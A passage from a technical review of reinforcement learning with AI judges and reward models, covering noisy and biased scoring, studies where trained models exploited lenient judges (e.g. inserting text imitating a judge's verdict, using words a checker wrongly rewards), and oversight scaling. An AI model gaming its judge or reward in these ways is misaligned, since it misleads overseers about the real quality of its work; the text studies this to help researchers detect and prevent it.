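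Suppose a good opening action deserves 3 points more than a poor one and the later scores are the same either way. The difference is 1.5 times the typical error in the action's own score, but only 0.67 times the typical error in the sum of that score and the later ones, so the algorithm needs five times as many attempts to detect it equally well from the sum. The agent's last action is affected by the noise in only one score. Noise therefore affects early decisions most, and these are often the most important ones, such as which file to edit or which statistical model to fit.

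The errors may not be independent either. A coach that misunderstands a task may misjudge all five actions in the same way. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is n(1 + (n − 1)ρ)s². For five turns, that is 15 times the variance of one score at ρ = 0.5 and 25 times at ρ = 1. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a measured correlation of 0.53 between an answer checker's failures on eight attempts at the same problem, although the problems' difficulty may explain part of this. No comparable figure seems to exist for a coach's scores within a single run.

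Summing scores is useful because the first action also affects what the agent can achieve later. But to the extent that a coach already accounts for those effects, the sum counts them twice and adds noise for no benefit. Giving each later score half the weight of the one before would reduce the factor of 5 to 1.33, but it would also give an action less credit for consequences several turns away.

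### Tests with deliberately corrupted scores

To test the learning equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, which they checked with unit tests. They then flipped some of the verdicts at random, so they knew the error rates exactly. Training used 10,239 problems with eight attempts at each, and they ran every setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 other problems on the first attempt. The table gives the results after 1,410 updates.

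| Good programs accepted (%) | Bad programs accepted (%) | J | Problems solved (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 | +8.0 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.7 | 18.6 | +5.8 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 | +3.2 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.3 | 14.6 | +1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.0 | 13.4 | +0.6 |
| 50 | 60 | −0.1 | 0.16 | −12.6 |

The direction of every result matches the sign of J, and among the positive values, a higher J gave a larger gain. This is good evidence that random errors slow training, but weaker evidence that slowing it is their only effect, because the runs ended while the actors were still improving. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say what level the noisy runs would have eventually reached.

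In the two settings with a J of 0.3, the model learned more from the coach that made only false rejections than from the one that made only false acceptances. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their late-phase formulas, but those formulas predict the opposite, because p eventually falls faster when there are no false rejections. The learning equation does explain the result when applied to the start of training. With 87 per cent of attempts bad, and treating all problems as equally hard, the advantage gap is 1.56 for the coach with false rejections and 0.68 for the one with false acceptances. Only 17 per cent of the programs that the second coach accepts are correct.

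The extra errors that weak coaches make tend to be false acceptances, as in Naik and colleagues' tests. On hard tasks, where the actor mostly fails, false acceptances slow training more than false rejections do.

The equation fits the run with a J of −0.1 less well. The actor lost almost all its ability, although a coach barely worse than chance should damage it slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing actor wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as zero, lowering the effective J further.

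Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report much greater tolerance of random scoring errors. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and measured the average share of tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they either reversed every test result for all 16 attempts, with a fixed probability, or reversed none. In a second experiment, they varied the rates of false rejections and false acceptances separately, in a grid of 25 combinations from 5 to 50 per cent.

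The peak scores in the grid all lie between 0.781 and 0.906, while training with correct results peaked at 0.900. The effect of noise is clearer when measured from the untrained model's score of 0.487. The lowest peak in the grid is a gain of 0.294, compared with 0.413 for training with correct results. The table shows the settings where both error rates are equal. The late average covers two fixed evaluations near the end of training, so unlike the peak score, it isn't raised by selecting the best evaluation.

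| Both error rates | J | Grid, peak | Main experiment, peak | Main experiment, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.885 |
| 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.869 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.851 | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.781 | 0.599 | 0.355 |

When both error rates are 50 per cent, the verdicts contain no information about which programs work. Yet the actor's score in the grid rose from 0.487 to 0.781, which is 71 per cent of the gain from training on correct results. This is probably because answers without a code block received a fixed penalty, which the random flips did not change. Many early answers ran out of tokens before reaching any code, so the actor could improve a lot just by learning to finish its answers.

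So only the last 0.12 or so of the gain, from 0.781 to 0.900, clearly depended on the coach distinguishing right programs from wrong ones. A coach with a J of 0.4 produced about three quarters of that gain. These shares are rough because each grid setting comes from essentially one run. The main experiment repeated each setting three to six times. Its late average at 50 per cent fell below the untrained score, although the runs varied widely.

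The grid also can't show which kind of error is worse, because Plesner and colleagues applied each error to a whole group of attempts or not at all. If only one of the two errors occurs, every attempt in the group gets the same score, which leaves nothing to compare. If both occur, the scores reverse. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the chance of either outcome.

A coach that scores each attempt separately makes errors that are more harmful than reversing the scores of whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the scores of 10 per cent of attempts individually, Qwen3-8B's peak fell from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups. For a second actor, GLM4 9B, the peak fell from 0.905 to 0.866 with individual reversals and to 0.900 with group reversals.

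Late in training, all 16 attempts at a problem may be correct. Reversing the scores of the whole group leaves them equal, so it has no effect on training. Reversing one attempt's score gives it a 0 among fifteen 1s, and after division by the standard deviation, that correct program has an advantage of about −3.9. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of reversal, at least one such mistake occurs in 81 per cent of these groups. The headline result, that 20 per cent noise lowers performance by less than a point, therefore describes a milder problem than the one a coach that scores single actions would cause.

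In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested random scoring errors by training models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on long sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors delayed learning but hardly changed the final scores. Gupta and Joshi note one exception, which is that the larger model ended with a lower score when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

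A model can also improve under noisy scores for reasons unrelated to the coach. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on problems from a 2025 competition. The explanation is still disputed. The model may have seen the test problems before, or a limit on the size of updates may have favoured behaviour it already had. An experiment on coaches needs a control run with uninformative scores, because researchers may otherwise credit the coach with progress that would have happened anyway.

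### Why some studies found more damage

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, however, Zhu and Kang (2026) got much worse results when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. They used the model's own wrong answers, after removing the 16.4 per cent that turned out to be correct or questionable. The trained model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained with correct answers, and no higher than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

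These errors stay the same from one attempt to the next, so they are not random in the learning equation's sense. Where the reference is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one. For that problem g is zero, so J can't be positive, and extra attempts only repeat the scoring error. An average J over all problems would hide this. The actor also produced the wrong answers easily, and its average reward during training was 149 per cent higher than with correct references.

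The papers' results conflict less than their titles do. Zhu and Kang's actor lost a little over 3 points on MATH-500 when half of the references were wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent on the same test instead of 75.9. That is a loss of almost 4 points, but Lv and colleagues emphasise the model's rise from a starting score of 4.8 per cent. Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies between actors. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of the rewards were wrong, even though J was still 0.4.

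Zhu and Kang found similar damage from real mistakes. They found errors in 62 per cent of the 600 tasks they checked from a widely used set in which a model turns questions into database queries. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected tasks than on the originals. An algorithm designed to compensate for random errors did not reliably help, even in the mathematics experiments, where they gave it the true error rate.

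Persistent errors aren't always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines unit tests that pass the same faulty programs every time. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. The amount of faulty code they rewarded stayed flat throughout training. The harm from persistent errors depends largely on whether the actor learns to exploit them.

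Even purely random errors can lower the final result if training includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model, as MAPPA's does. The penalty pulls the actor back while the rewards pull it forward, and a weaker signal moves the balance point closer to the start. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that the actor then ends up strictly worse than with correct rewards, however long it trains. In their model, the final share of good attempts, s, satisfies

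ln( s/(1 − s) ) = ln( s₀/(1 − s₀) ) + J/(βσ)

where s₀ is the share before training, β is the weight of the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of the scores at the end point.

If an actor starts with 20 per cent good attempts and β is 1, this formula gives a final share of 68 per cent with a perfect coach, 61 per cent with the strong coach from the earlier example and 36 per cent with the weak one. But 1 is a very large penalty weight. At 0.05, all three coaches would take the actor above 99.9 per cent. The loss that the theorem proves can therefore be too small to matter when the penalty is light.

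In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random scoring errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs had a fixed length and lacked the usual limit on how far one update can shift a probability. Restoring the limit in a short test recovered about 6 points. The training set-up therefore probably contributed as much to the largest losses as the noise did.

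Results from real judges are harder to explain by random errors alone. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81 per cent or less left the actor worse than before training, while those with 92 per cent or more improved it. A judge that is right 81 per cent of the time about both good and bad answers has a J of 0.62, so under the learning equation its actor should still have improved, only more slowly. The weaker judges must therefore have differed from the better ones in more than the amount of random error, unless their error rates on the actor's answers were much higher than their accuracy suggests.

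### Why an accurate coach can teach slowly

A coach without any noise can still be a slow teacher if its scores have too little spread. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this for reward models, which give each output a fixed score. They show that the time T an actor needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount satisfies

T ≥ c · V^(−1/3)

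Here V is the reward spread, the variance of the coach's scores over the outputs the actor would produce before training, averaged over the training prompts. The constant c depends on the size of the improvement, the drift penalty, the length of the outputs and the actor's network. The formula does not include the coach's accuracy. If one coach has a thousandth of another's spread, the minimum time is ten times as long.

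The bound applies to true quality as well as to the coach's own scores. The proof first uses the fact that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, shrinks along with the spread. Razin and colleagues then show that the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts, so the actor improves slowly for a long time. Because the bound gives only a minimum training time, a large spread allows fast learning but doesn't guarantee it.

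Papers on this topic define accuracy as the share of output pairs that a coach ranks correctly. A coach that scores a poor, a fair and an excellent answer 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 is perfectly accurate, but its scores have almost no spread. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a simplified actor with a separate parameter for every output, training with such a coach can be arbitrarily slow, while training with a coach that ranks nearly all pairs wrongly can be fast. The second coach only has to score one excellent answer much higher than everything else.

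Algorithms that divide by the standard deviation of each group's scores would undo this kind of compression, because they would spread 7.00, 7.01 and 7.02 back out. The theorem doesn't include that step. But dividing helps only if the scores record the small differences and those differences aren't too small relative to the coach's random errors. A language model that scores in whole numbers would give all three answers a 7. If its scores also vary randomly by half a point, a real difference of 0.01 is lost, and the division magnifies the random variation too.

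The experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other attempts from each attempt's score but does not divide by the standard deviation. The actor was Pythia-2.8B, and scores from a high-quality reward model stood in for true quality. Razin and colleagues trained five other reward models as coaches, varying the share of training examples that came from the actor's own outputs. They also compressed the true scores without changing their ranking. They put all the coaches' scores on a common scale to make the comparison fair. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

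| Coach | Reward spread | Accuracy on the actor's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the actor's outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Trained only on other outputs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True scores | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The squeezed coach ranked every pair correctly but raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate coaches. For the first couple of passes through the data, an imperfect coach worked better than the true scores. After one pass, improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with a coach's spread and −0.28 with its accuracy on the actor's own outputs. An average of spread and accuracy predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from very few coaches, one of which was built to be accurate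 and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general.

The advantage of the less accurate coaches was temporary. With longer training, the true quality of models trained with them levelled off earlier than that of models trained on the true scores, and sometimes fell. Accurate coaches also achieved a given quality with less drift from the original model. The experiment supports choosing a coach with enough spread in its scores when the training budget is small, but it doesn't support using an inaccurate coach for a long run.

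The spread of scores depends on the actor as well as the coach. A demanding frontier model might give every attempt by a small actor a 1 or a 2, while a more lenient coach distinguishes the hopeless attempts from the promising ones. Once the actor improves, the lenient coach might give everything a 9, and the demanding one would teach better. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this for their simplified actor. They construct two coaches and two families of actors so that each coach trains one family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, even though all the actors start at the same level.

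They then tested four public reward models on several actors from the Pythia and Llama-3.2 families. The coach that produced the largest gain in true quality differed from actor to actor. The most accurate coach was not always the best, whether they measured accuracy on the actor's outputs or on other outputs. The coach with the lowest score on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, had the largest spread for every actor. It also produced the largest rise in its own scores, but because it was inaccurate, true quality did not rise to match.

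## When the actor learns the coach's mistakes

If a weak coach's extra errors are random, as Li and colleagues expect, they only slow training. But Naik and colleagues' tests on olympiad proofs suggest that the errors are not purely random, because the smaller judges accepted flawed proofs more often as well as less consistently. An actor can learn to exploit this bias toward leniency.

Averaging many scores reduces random error but not bias. If a coach tends to give tidy but wrong solutions an 8 when they deserve a 3, the average will stay near 8 however many scores the team collects.

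Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into this problem with large models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as coach. The coach solved about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The actor started slightly below that but soon overtook the coach. The coach judged every solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable votes.

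Accuracy on new problems rose to 72.6 per cent, more than half of the gain from training on true answers, which peaked at 77.3 per cent. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. About a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the actor's solutions contained text imitating a verdict by the judge or a critic. If such text misleads a coach, it usually does so in all eight votes. Exploitation was faster when the coach compared two solutions, although this is normally easier than judging one.

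The weak coach was therefore useful for a while, but a team without true answers would not have known when to stop.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Systematic errors, unlike random ones, depend on features of the task or the answer, such as length, wording or subject. Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error directly in their experiments on sums of decimal numbers, where moderate random errors only delayed learning. They built different systematic errors into an otherwise correct checker.

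| Error built into the checker | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right number | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Levels off early |
| Accepts any answer naming a certain programming language | Collapses |

Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6 per cent with a correct checker, 64.3 per cent with the polite word and 0.6 per cent with the programming language. The effects of the two words differed so much because the actor learned the behaviour that usually goes with each word. It still worked through the sum after the polite word, but after naming the programming language it wrote code that it could not run and made up the output.

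Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a feature t,

C(t) = average of A*(y) over all answers y that contain t

where A* is the advantage an answer would have with a perfect checker. If answers with the feature are common and better than average, the actor adopts the feature and keeps much of its skill. Learning stops once nearly every answer contains the feature, because the checker then accepts everything and all advantages are zero. If answers with the feature are common and worse than average, the actor unlearns the task. If they are rare and worse than average, the feature tends to disappear before it does any harm.

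A checker's error rate before training did not predict how well its actors turned out. One checker accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right number. Another accepted them on one side only, so it made fewer mistakes and had a better J before training. Its actors still ended up worse, apparently because it taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

Wrong rejections did less damage than wrong acceptances, even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. In that case, one actor learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. An actor earns more reward by getting around a wrong rejection, but it loses reward if it stops making a mistake that the checker accepts.

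Random errors of a similar size do less harm. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 per cent on six benchmarks. Randomly rejecting 10 per cent of correct answers lowered this to 47.8, and randomly accepting 10 per cent of wrong ones lowered it to 46.8.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) uses an audit of software that compares mathematical answers to argue that errors in real checkers are often systematic. According to Gupta and Joshi, the audit found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. This bias is probably harmless, since an actor gains little from missing large numbers by exactly one. The faulty unit tests in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* were similarly harmless. Gupta and Joshi conclude from such cases that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on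 whether the actor can find and reproduce the error.

Finding a mistake to exploit can take time and luck. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which training against the same kind of judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the actors exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. A short trial run with a weak coach could easily end before the problem appears.

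Models that score individual steps have the same weakness. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers used GRPO to train an actor on such a model's scores. When they rephrased the actor's answers, it lost 43 per cent of its gain in score, because that part of the gain had come from wording.

### How a fixed coach loses its accuracy

The learning equation for random errors treats a coach's acceptance rates as constants. With a biased coach, these rates change during training even if the coach doesn't, because its acceptance rate for bad answers is an average over different kinds of bad answer, and training changes how common each kind is.

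The table below uses invented numbers for a coach that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers, 30 per cent of obvious errors and 90 per cent of convincing ones. Each advantage is an acceptance rate minus the average score.

| Answer | Share early | Advantage early | Share later | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | +0.24 | 50% | −0.02 |
| Obvious error | 50% | −0.26 | 5% | −0.52 |
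| Convincing error | 10% | +0.34 | 45% | +0.08 |

Early on, the coach accepts 40 per cent of wrong answers and has a respectable J of 0.40. Training removes obvious errors, and accuracy rises. But convincing errors have the largest advantage from the start, and by the later stage they make up nine tenths of all errors. The coach itself has not changed, but it now accepts 84 per cent of wrong answers and its J is −0.04. Correct answers now have a negative advantage, and accuracy falls from this point on.

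Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a decline. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered school math problems from GSM8K and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou had the model answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

After training, the original model accepted 94 per cent of the answers, up from 72, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. Its J fell from 0.313 to 0.059. It accepted about 96 per cent of correct answers both before and after, so the whole drop came from accepting more wrong answers, which had become more convincing. When Zhou rewarded true correctness instead, the acceptance rate did not outpace accuracy.

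Larger judges had trouble with the same answers. The J of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fell from 0.377 to 0.165, even though the actor had never trained against it. Switching to a stronger coach after the actor has learned the first coach's mistakes would therefore solve only part of the problem.

The possible damage is smaller when the actor makes few mistakes. If p is the share of bad answers, and the coach accepts good answers at rate g and bad ones at rate b, its acceptance rate exceeds the actor's accuracy by

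p · b − (1 − p)(1 − g) ≤ p

An actor that is wrong 80 per cent of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and the gap for Zhou's trained model reached 74. When the models reasoned in writing and solved 76 to 88 per cent of the problems, the gap was only 9 to 13 points. So coaches are most vulnerable on hard tasks, which are also the tasks where a team most needs them.

### Twelve pairs of small models

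Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small actors against a range of separate judges, which allows a comparison of weak and strong coaches on one task. The actors were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After a first round of training on worked solutions, they solved 33 and 61 per cent, respectively, of 200 held-out GSM8K problems.

Each judge received a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer, and had to assess whether the solution's final answer was right. The reward was a number between 0 and 1 based on how strongly the judge favored "yes" over "no". Training used GRPO with eight attempts at each problem and ran for 150 to 250 steps.

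To measure exploitation, Wang set a fixed score threshold for each pair before training, chosen so that 80 per cent of the actor's correct answers passed. J therefore starts at 0.80 minus the share of wrong answers that passed. Wang doesn't report the share of correct answers that passed later, but it can't exceed 1, so the later J is at most 1 minus the share of wrong answers that passed at that stage. In the table, "late" means steps 101 to 150, and the last column gives the accuracy at step 150.

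| Actor | Coach | Wrong answers accepted, start → late (%) | J at start | J late, at most | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 43 → 99 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45 → 99 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 45 → 91 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 27 → 86 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 27 → 89 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
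| 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | 28 → 76 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 16 → 47 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 55 → 99 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56 → 98 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 54 → 91 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 36 → 78 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 22 → 54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Every coach began with a clearly positive J, so if their errors had been random, every actor should have improved, though at different speeds. No actor gained more than 3.7 points at any evaluation, averaged over its runs, and most ended below where they started. The small actor's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.09 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coach but stayed at 0.33 with the 7-billion-parameter one. If the smaller coach still accepted 80 per cent of correct answers late in training, its J was −0.19 at that point.

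As a control, Wang repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, twice for each actor, and tested the trained actors on 500 problems. The larger actor gained 5.4 points (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so it did lose some improvement when judges set the reward. The smaller actor gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance. The 7-billion-parameter coach may therefore have been about as good for the small actor as the answer key, since this training recipe hardly helped that actor with either. But the recipe can't explain the steep losses under the weaker coaches.

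Some of this would not have been visible in the training logs. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen coach, the small actor's accuracy on its training attempts rose from 24 to 39 per cent before declining. Wang tested the actor after 50 steps and found that accuracy had risen by 13 points when it sampled its answers, but by only 0.4 points when it always took the most probable next token. The actor was giving its usual answers more consistently but had not become noticeably better at solving the problems.

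The wrong answers that passed looked like ordinary solutions and were generally no longer than the ones the judges caught, so a filter for odd or padded text would have missed them. Of 220 that an AI agent classified, 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity.

The experiment is small, with two to four runs per pair, one dataset, one judging prompt, and no coach larger than 8 billion parameters. The judges answered in a single word without reasoning first, and training had no penalty for drifting from the original model. MAPPA's coaches wrote out their evaluations and saw program output, and its training included a drift penalty, so the losses there would probably be smaller. But Kenton and colleagues' judge also reasoned before deciding, and their actor still exploited it.

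Weak and strong coaches differ in a similar way on medical questions. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges graded answers against a list of criteria. Under a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answer did not meet grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training, a trend that did not appear under a strong judge.

### The coach's own skill or its distance from the actor

Strong coaches held up better in these experiments, but the results don't show whether this depends on the coach's own skill or on its skill relative to the actor's. If the coach's own skill determines how far an actor can exploit it, a coach that works today should also work for the next, more capable actor. But if relative skill matters, every better actor needs a better coach, and a developer training the most capable models will run out of better coaches.

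Kenton and colleagues favour the gap account and present exploitation as worst when the judge is weaker than the actor. When they weakened their judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the actor exploited it sooner. But weakening the judge lowers its skill and also widens the gap, so this result fits both accounts.

The gap account also has a theoretical basis. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) treats oversight as a game between players of unequal ability, rated as in chess. Across a gap of 400 rating points, oversight succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time in debates and 9.4 per cent in a war game. However, neither player in these games is trained on the other's verdicts, so the results provide little evidence of how fast a coach's judgment deteriorates.

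Wang's pairs were meant to separate the two accounts. The study measures a judge's skill as its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The judge's lead over the actor is then

lead = ln( AUC/(1 − AUC) ) − ln( accuracy/(1 − accuracy) )

where the accuracy is the actor's before training. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen coach had a lead of 2.40 over the small actor, and the 7-billion-parameter one had a lead of 1.49 over the larger actor. If the lead were decisive, the 3-billion-parameter coach should have lasted at least as long. Instead, its acceptance of wrong answers made half of its possible rise towards 100 per cent after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the larger coach. A second comparison came out the same way, with 19 steps for a lead of 1.76 and 37 steps for a lead of 0.99.

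Across all 12 pairs, the eventual rise in accepted errors had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). This suggests that the judge's own skill matters more than its lead, but the evidence is not decisive because the interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero. For any one actor, the lead is the judge's skill minus a constant, so both measures rank that actor's coaches identically. Only comparisons between actors can distinguish the two explanations, and there were only two actors.

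Four of the judges coached both actors, with mixed results. Before training, all four accepted a larger share of the bigger actor's errors, as the gap account would predict. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found, outside training, that one fixed judge caught far fewer of a strong model's errors than of a weak one's. During training, though, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen coach lasted longer against the bigger actor (37 steps) than against the smaller (26). The 7-billion-parameter Qwen coach lasted about 90 steps against the bigger actor and 192 against the smaller, but most of that difference disappears with a lower threshold for exploitation.

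The study also has almost no data on coaches weaker than their actors, the case that matters most for the gap account. The only smaller coach, Qwen3 0.6B, belongs to a newer model family and solved nearly as many problems as its actor (58.5 against 61 per cent). Its results were close to those of the 1.5-billion-parameter coach, but that coach already accepted almost everything by the end, so the effect of a worse coach would have been hard to distinguish.

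A coach's AUC before training doesn't fully predict how often the actor will fool it, either. Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo-2 7B started with similar AUCs, 0.84 and 0.83, but the small actor eventually got 76 per cent of its errors past Llama and 89 per cent past OLMo. Whichever account is right, a team learns most by testing a candidate coach on wrong answers from its own actor and repeating the test as the actor changes.

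### MAPPA's preference for regression

A strong coach can be biased too. In the data-science experiment, Li and colleagues' Gemini coach scored work on regression tasks higher than work on classification tasks, which involve predicting a category. The table gives the difference in points out of 10.

| Stage of training | Data Engineer | Modeler | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.15 | 0.51 | 1.80 |
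| After 11 passes | 1.40 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| After 21 passes | 1.67 | 1.02 | 0.77 |

Success on classification tasks rose from 43.8 to 56.2 per cent, then fell back to 43.8, while success on regression tasks rose from 62.5 to 87.5 per cent and stayed there. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents specialised in regression because they learned to exploit the coach's preference.

An agent can't choose its task, however, and a bonus that depends only on the task does not favour any action over another. If the coach adds δ points to every score on a regression task, the extra term in the expected update is

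E[ δ · ∇ log π(a | s) ] = δ · Σ_a π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = δ · ∇ Σ_a π(a | s) = δ · ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the algorithm can't make all of them more likely at once. The bonus pushes up the probability of each action the agent tries, in proportion to how often the agent tries it, and these pushes cancel on average.

MAPPA's normalisation over the whole batch doesn't change this much. The bonus raises the batch average, which again shifts all scores on a task equally. It also widens the spread, which shrinks every update by the same factor. If half the tasks were classification and half regression, with a bonus of 1.5 points and an ordinary spread of 2 points, updates would shrink by about 6 per cent.

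Part of the difference in scores was probably justified, because regression runs succeeded more often from the start. If successful runs averaged 8 points and failed ones 3, the success rates alone would produce a difference of 0.9 points before training, 1.6 after 11 passes and 2.2 after 21. This could explain why the Data Engineer's difference grew. The growth would then be a result of the decline in classification, not its cause. It doesn't explain why the Analyst's difference shrank.

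The coach's instructions also contributed, because they cap the Analyst's score less strictly for regression than for classification. A classifier that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, which limits the Analyst to 3 points. A regression model that always predicts the average has a typical error of one standard deviation. If the values follow a bell curve and span six standard deviations, this error is 17 per cent of their range, which limits the Analyst to 8 points. The caps probably didn't cause the decline in classification, though, since the Analyst could raise its limit from 3 to 9 by classifying well but only from 8 to 9 by improving its regressions.

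The coach's bias could have caused the specialisation only if it affected different actions on the same task differently. The coach might, for example, have given higher scores to a coding style that suits regression, even on classification tasks. Or it might have separated good work from bad by a wider margin on regression tasks. If good and poor work scored 9 and 5 on regression but 6.5 and 5.5 on classification, regression would have four times the effect on the agent's parameters. All tasks share those parameters, so classification could suffer where the two need different approaches. Li and colleagues report only average scores, which can't show either pattern.

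A constant bonus could also have had an effect because it cancels out only on average, and real training takes sizeable steps from small batches. In each batch, the bonus makes the agents more likely to repeat whatever they just tried on regression tasks and less likely to do so on classification tasks. Over many steps, this might make their regression work more consistent and their classification work more erratic. Logs of how much the agents' answers varied on each type of task would show whether this happened.

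The rise and fall in classification may also be noise. The figures represent 7, 9 and 7 successes in 16 runs, on four tasks, from a single training run. Each has a standard error of about 12 points, as large as the rise and fall. Repeating the training several times, with and without a constant added to all regression scores, would show whether the decline is real and whether such a bonus matters. Normalising the two types of task separately in further runs would test whether regression had simply had more influence on training.

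## What happens when only the coach's size changes

The most direct test of how strong a coach must be is to train the same actor on the same task several times and change only the coach. Wang did this with school mathematics, and every coach below 7 billion parameters made its actor less accurate. Other researchers have since made similar comparisons for story writing, everyday requests, search, shopping and phone apps. Larger coaches kept producing better actors in some of these comparisons, but in others the gains stopped at a modest coach size.

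How the trained actors are graded also matters. A program that checks whether a task succeeded is hard to fool, but several of these experiments use another language model for the final grade.

### Stories, where larger coaches kept helping

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compares coaches with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters for a 4-billion-parameter actor that writes short stories. All are Qwen3 models. The actor writes two stories for each prompt, and the coach picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the actor to make the preferred story more likely and the rejected one less likely.

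The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. They then trained each coach to agree with this judge, which they also used to grade the actors by comparing their stories. The grades are Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons and a 400-point lead about 91 per cent.

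Some coaches gave their verdict immediately and others reasoned first. The table gives the average rating of each actor's five best snapshots during training.

| Coach | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1467 | 1326 |
| 8B | 1513 | 1488 |
| 14B | 1630 | 1437 |

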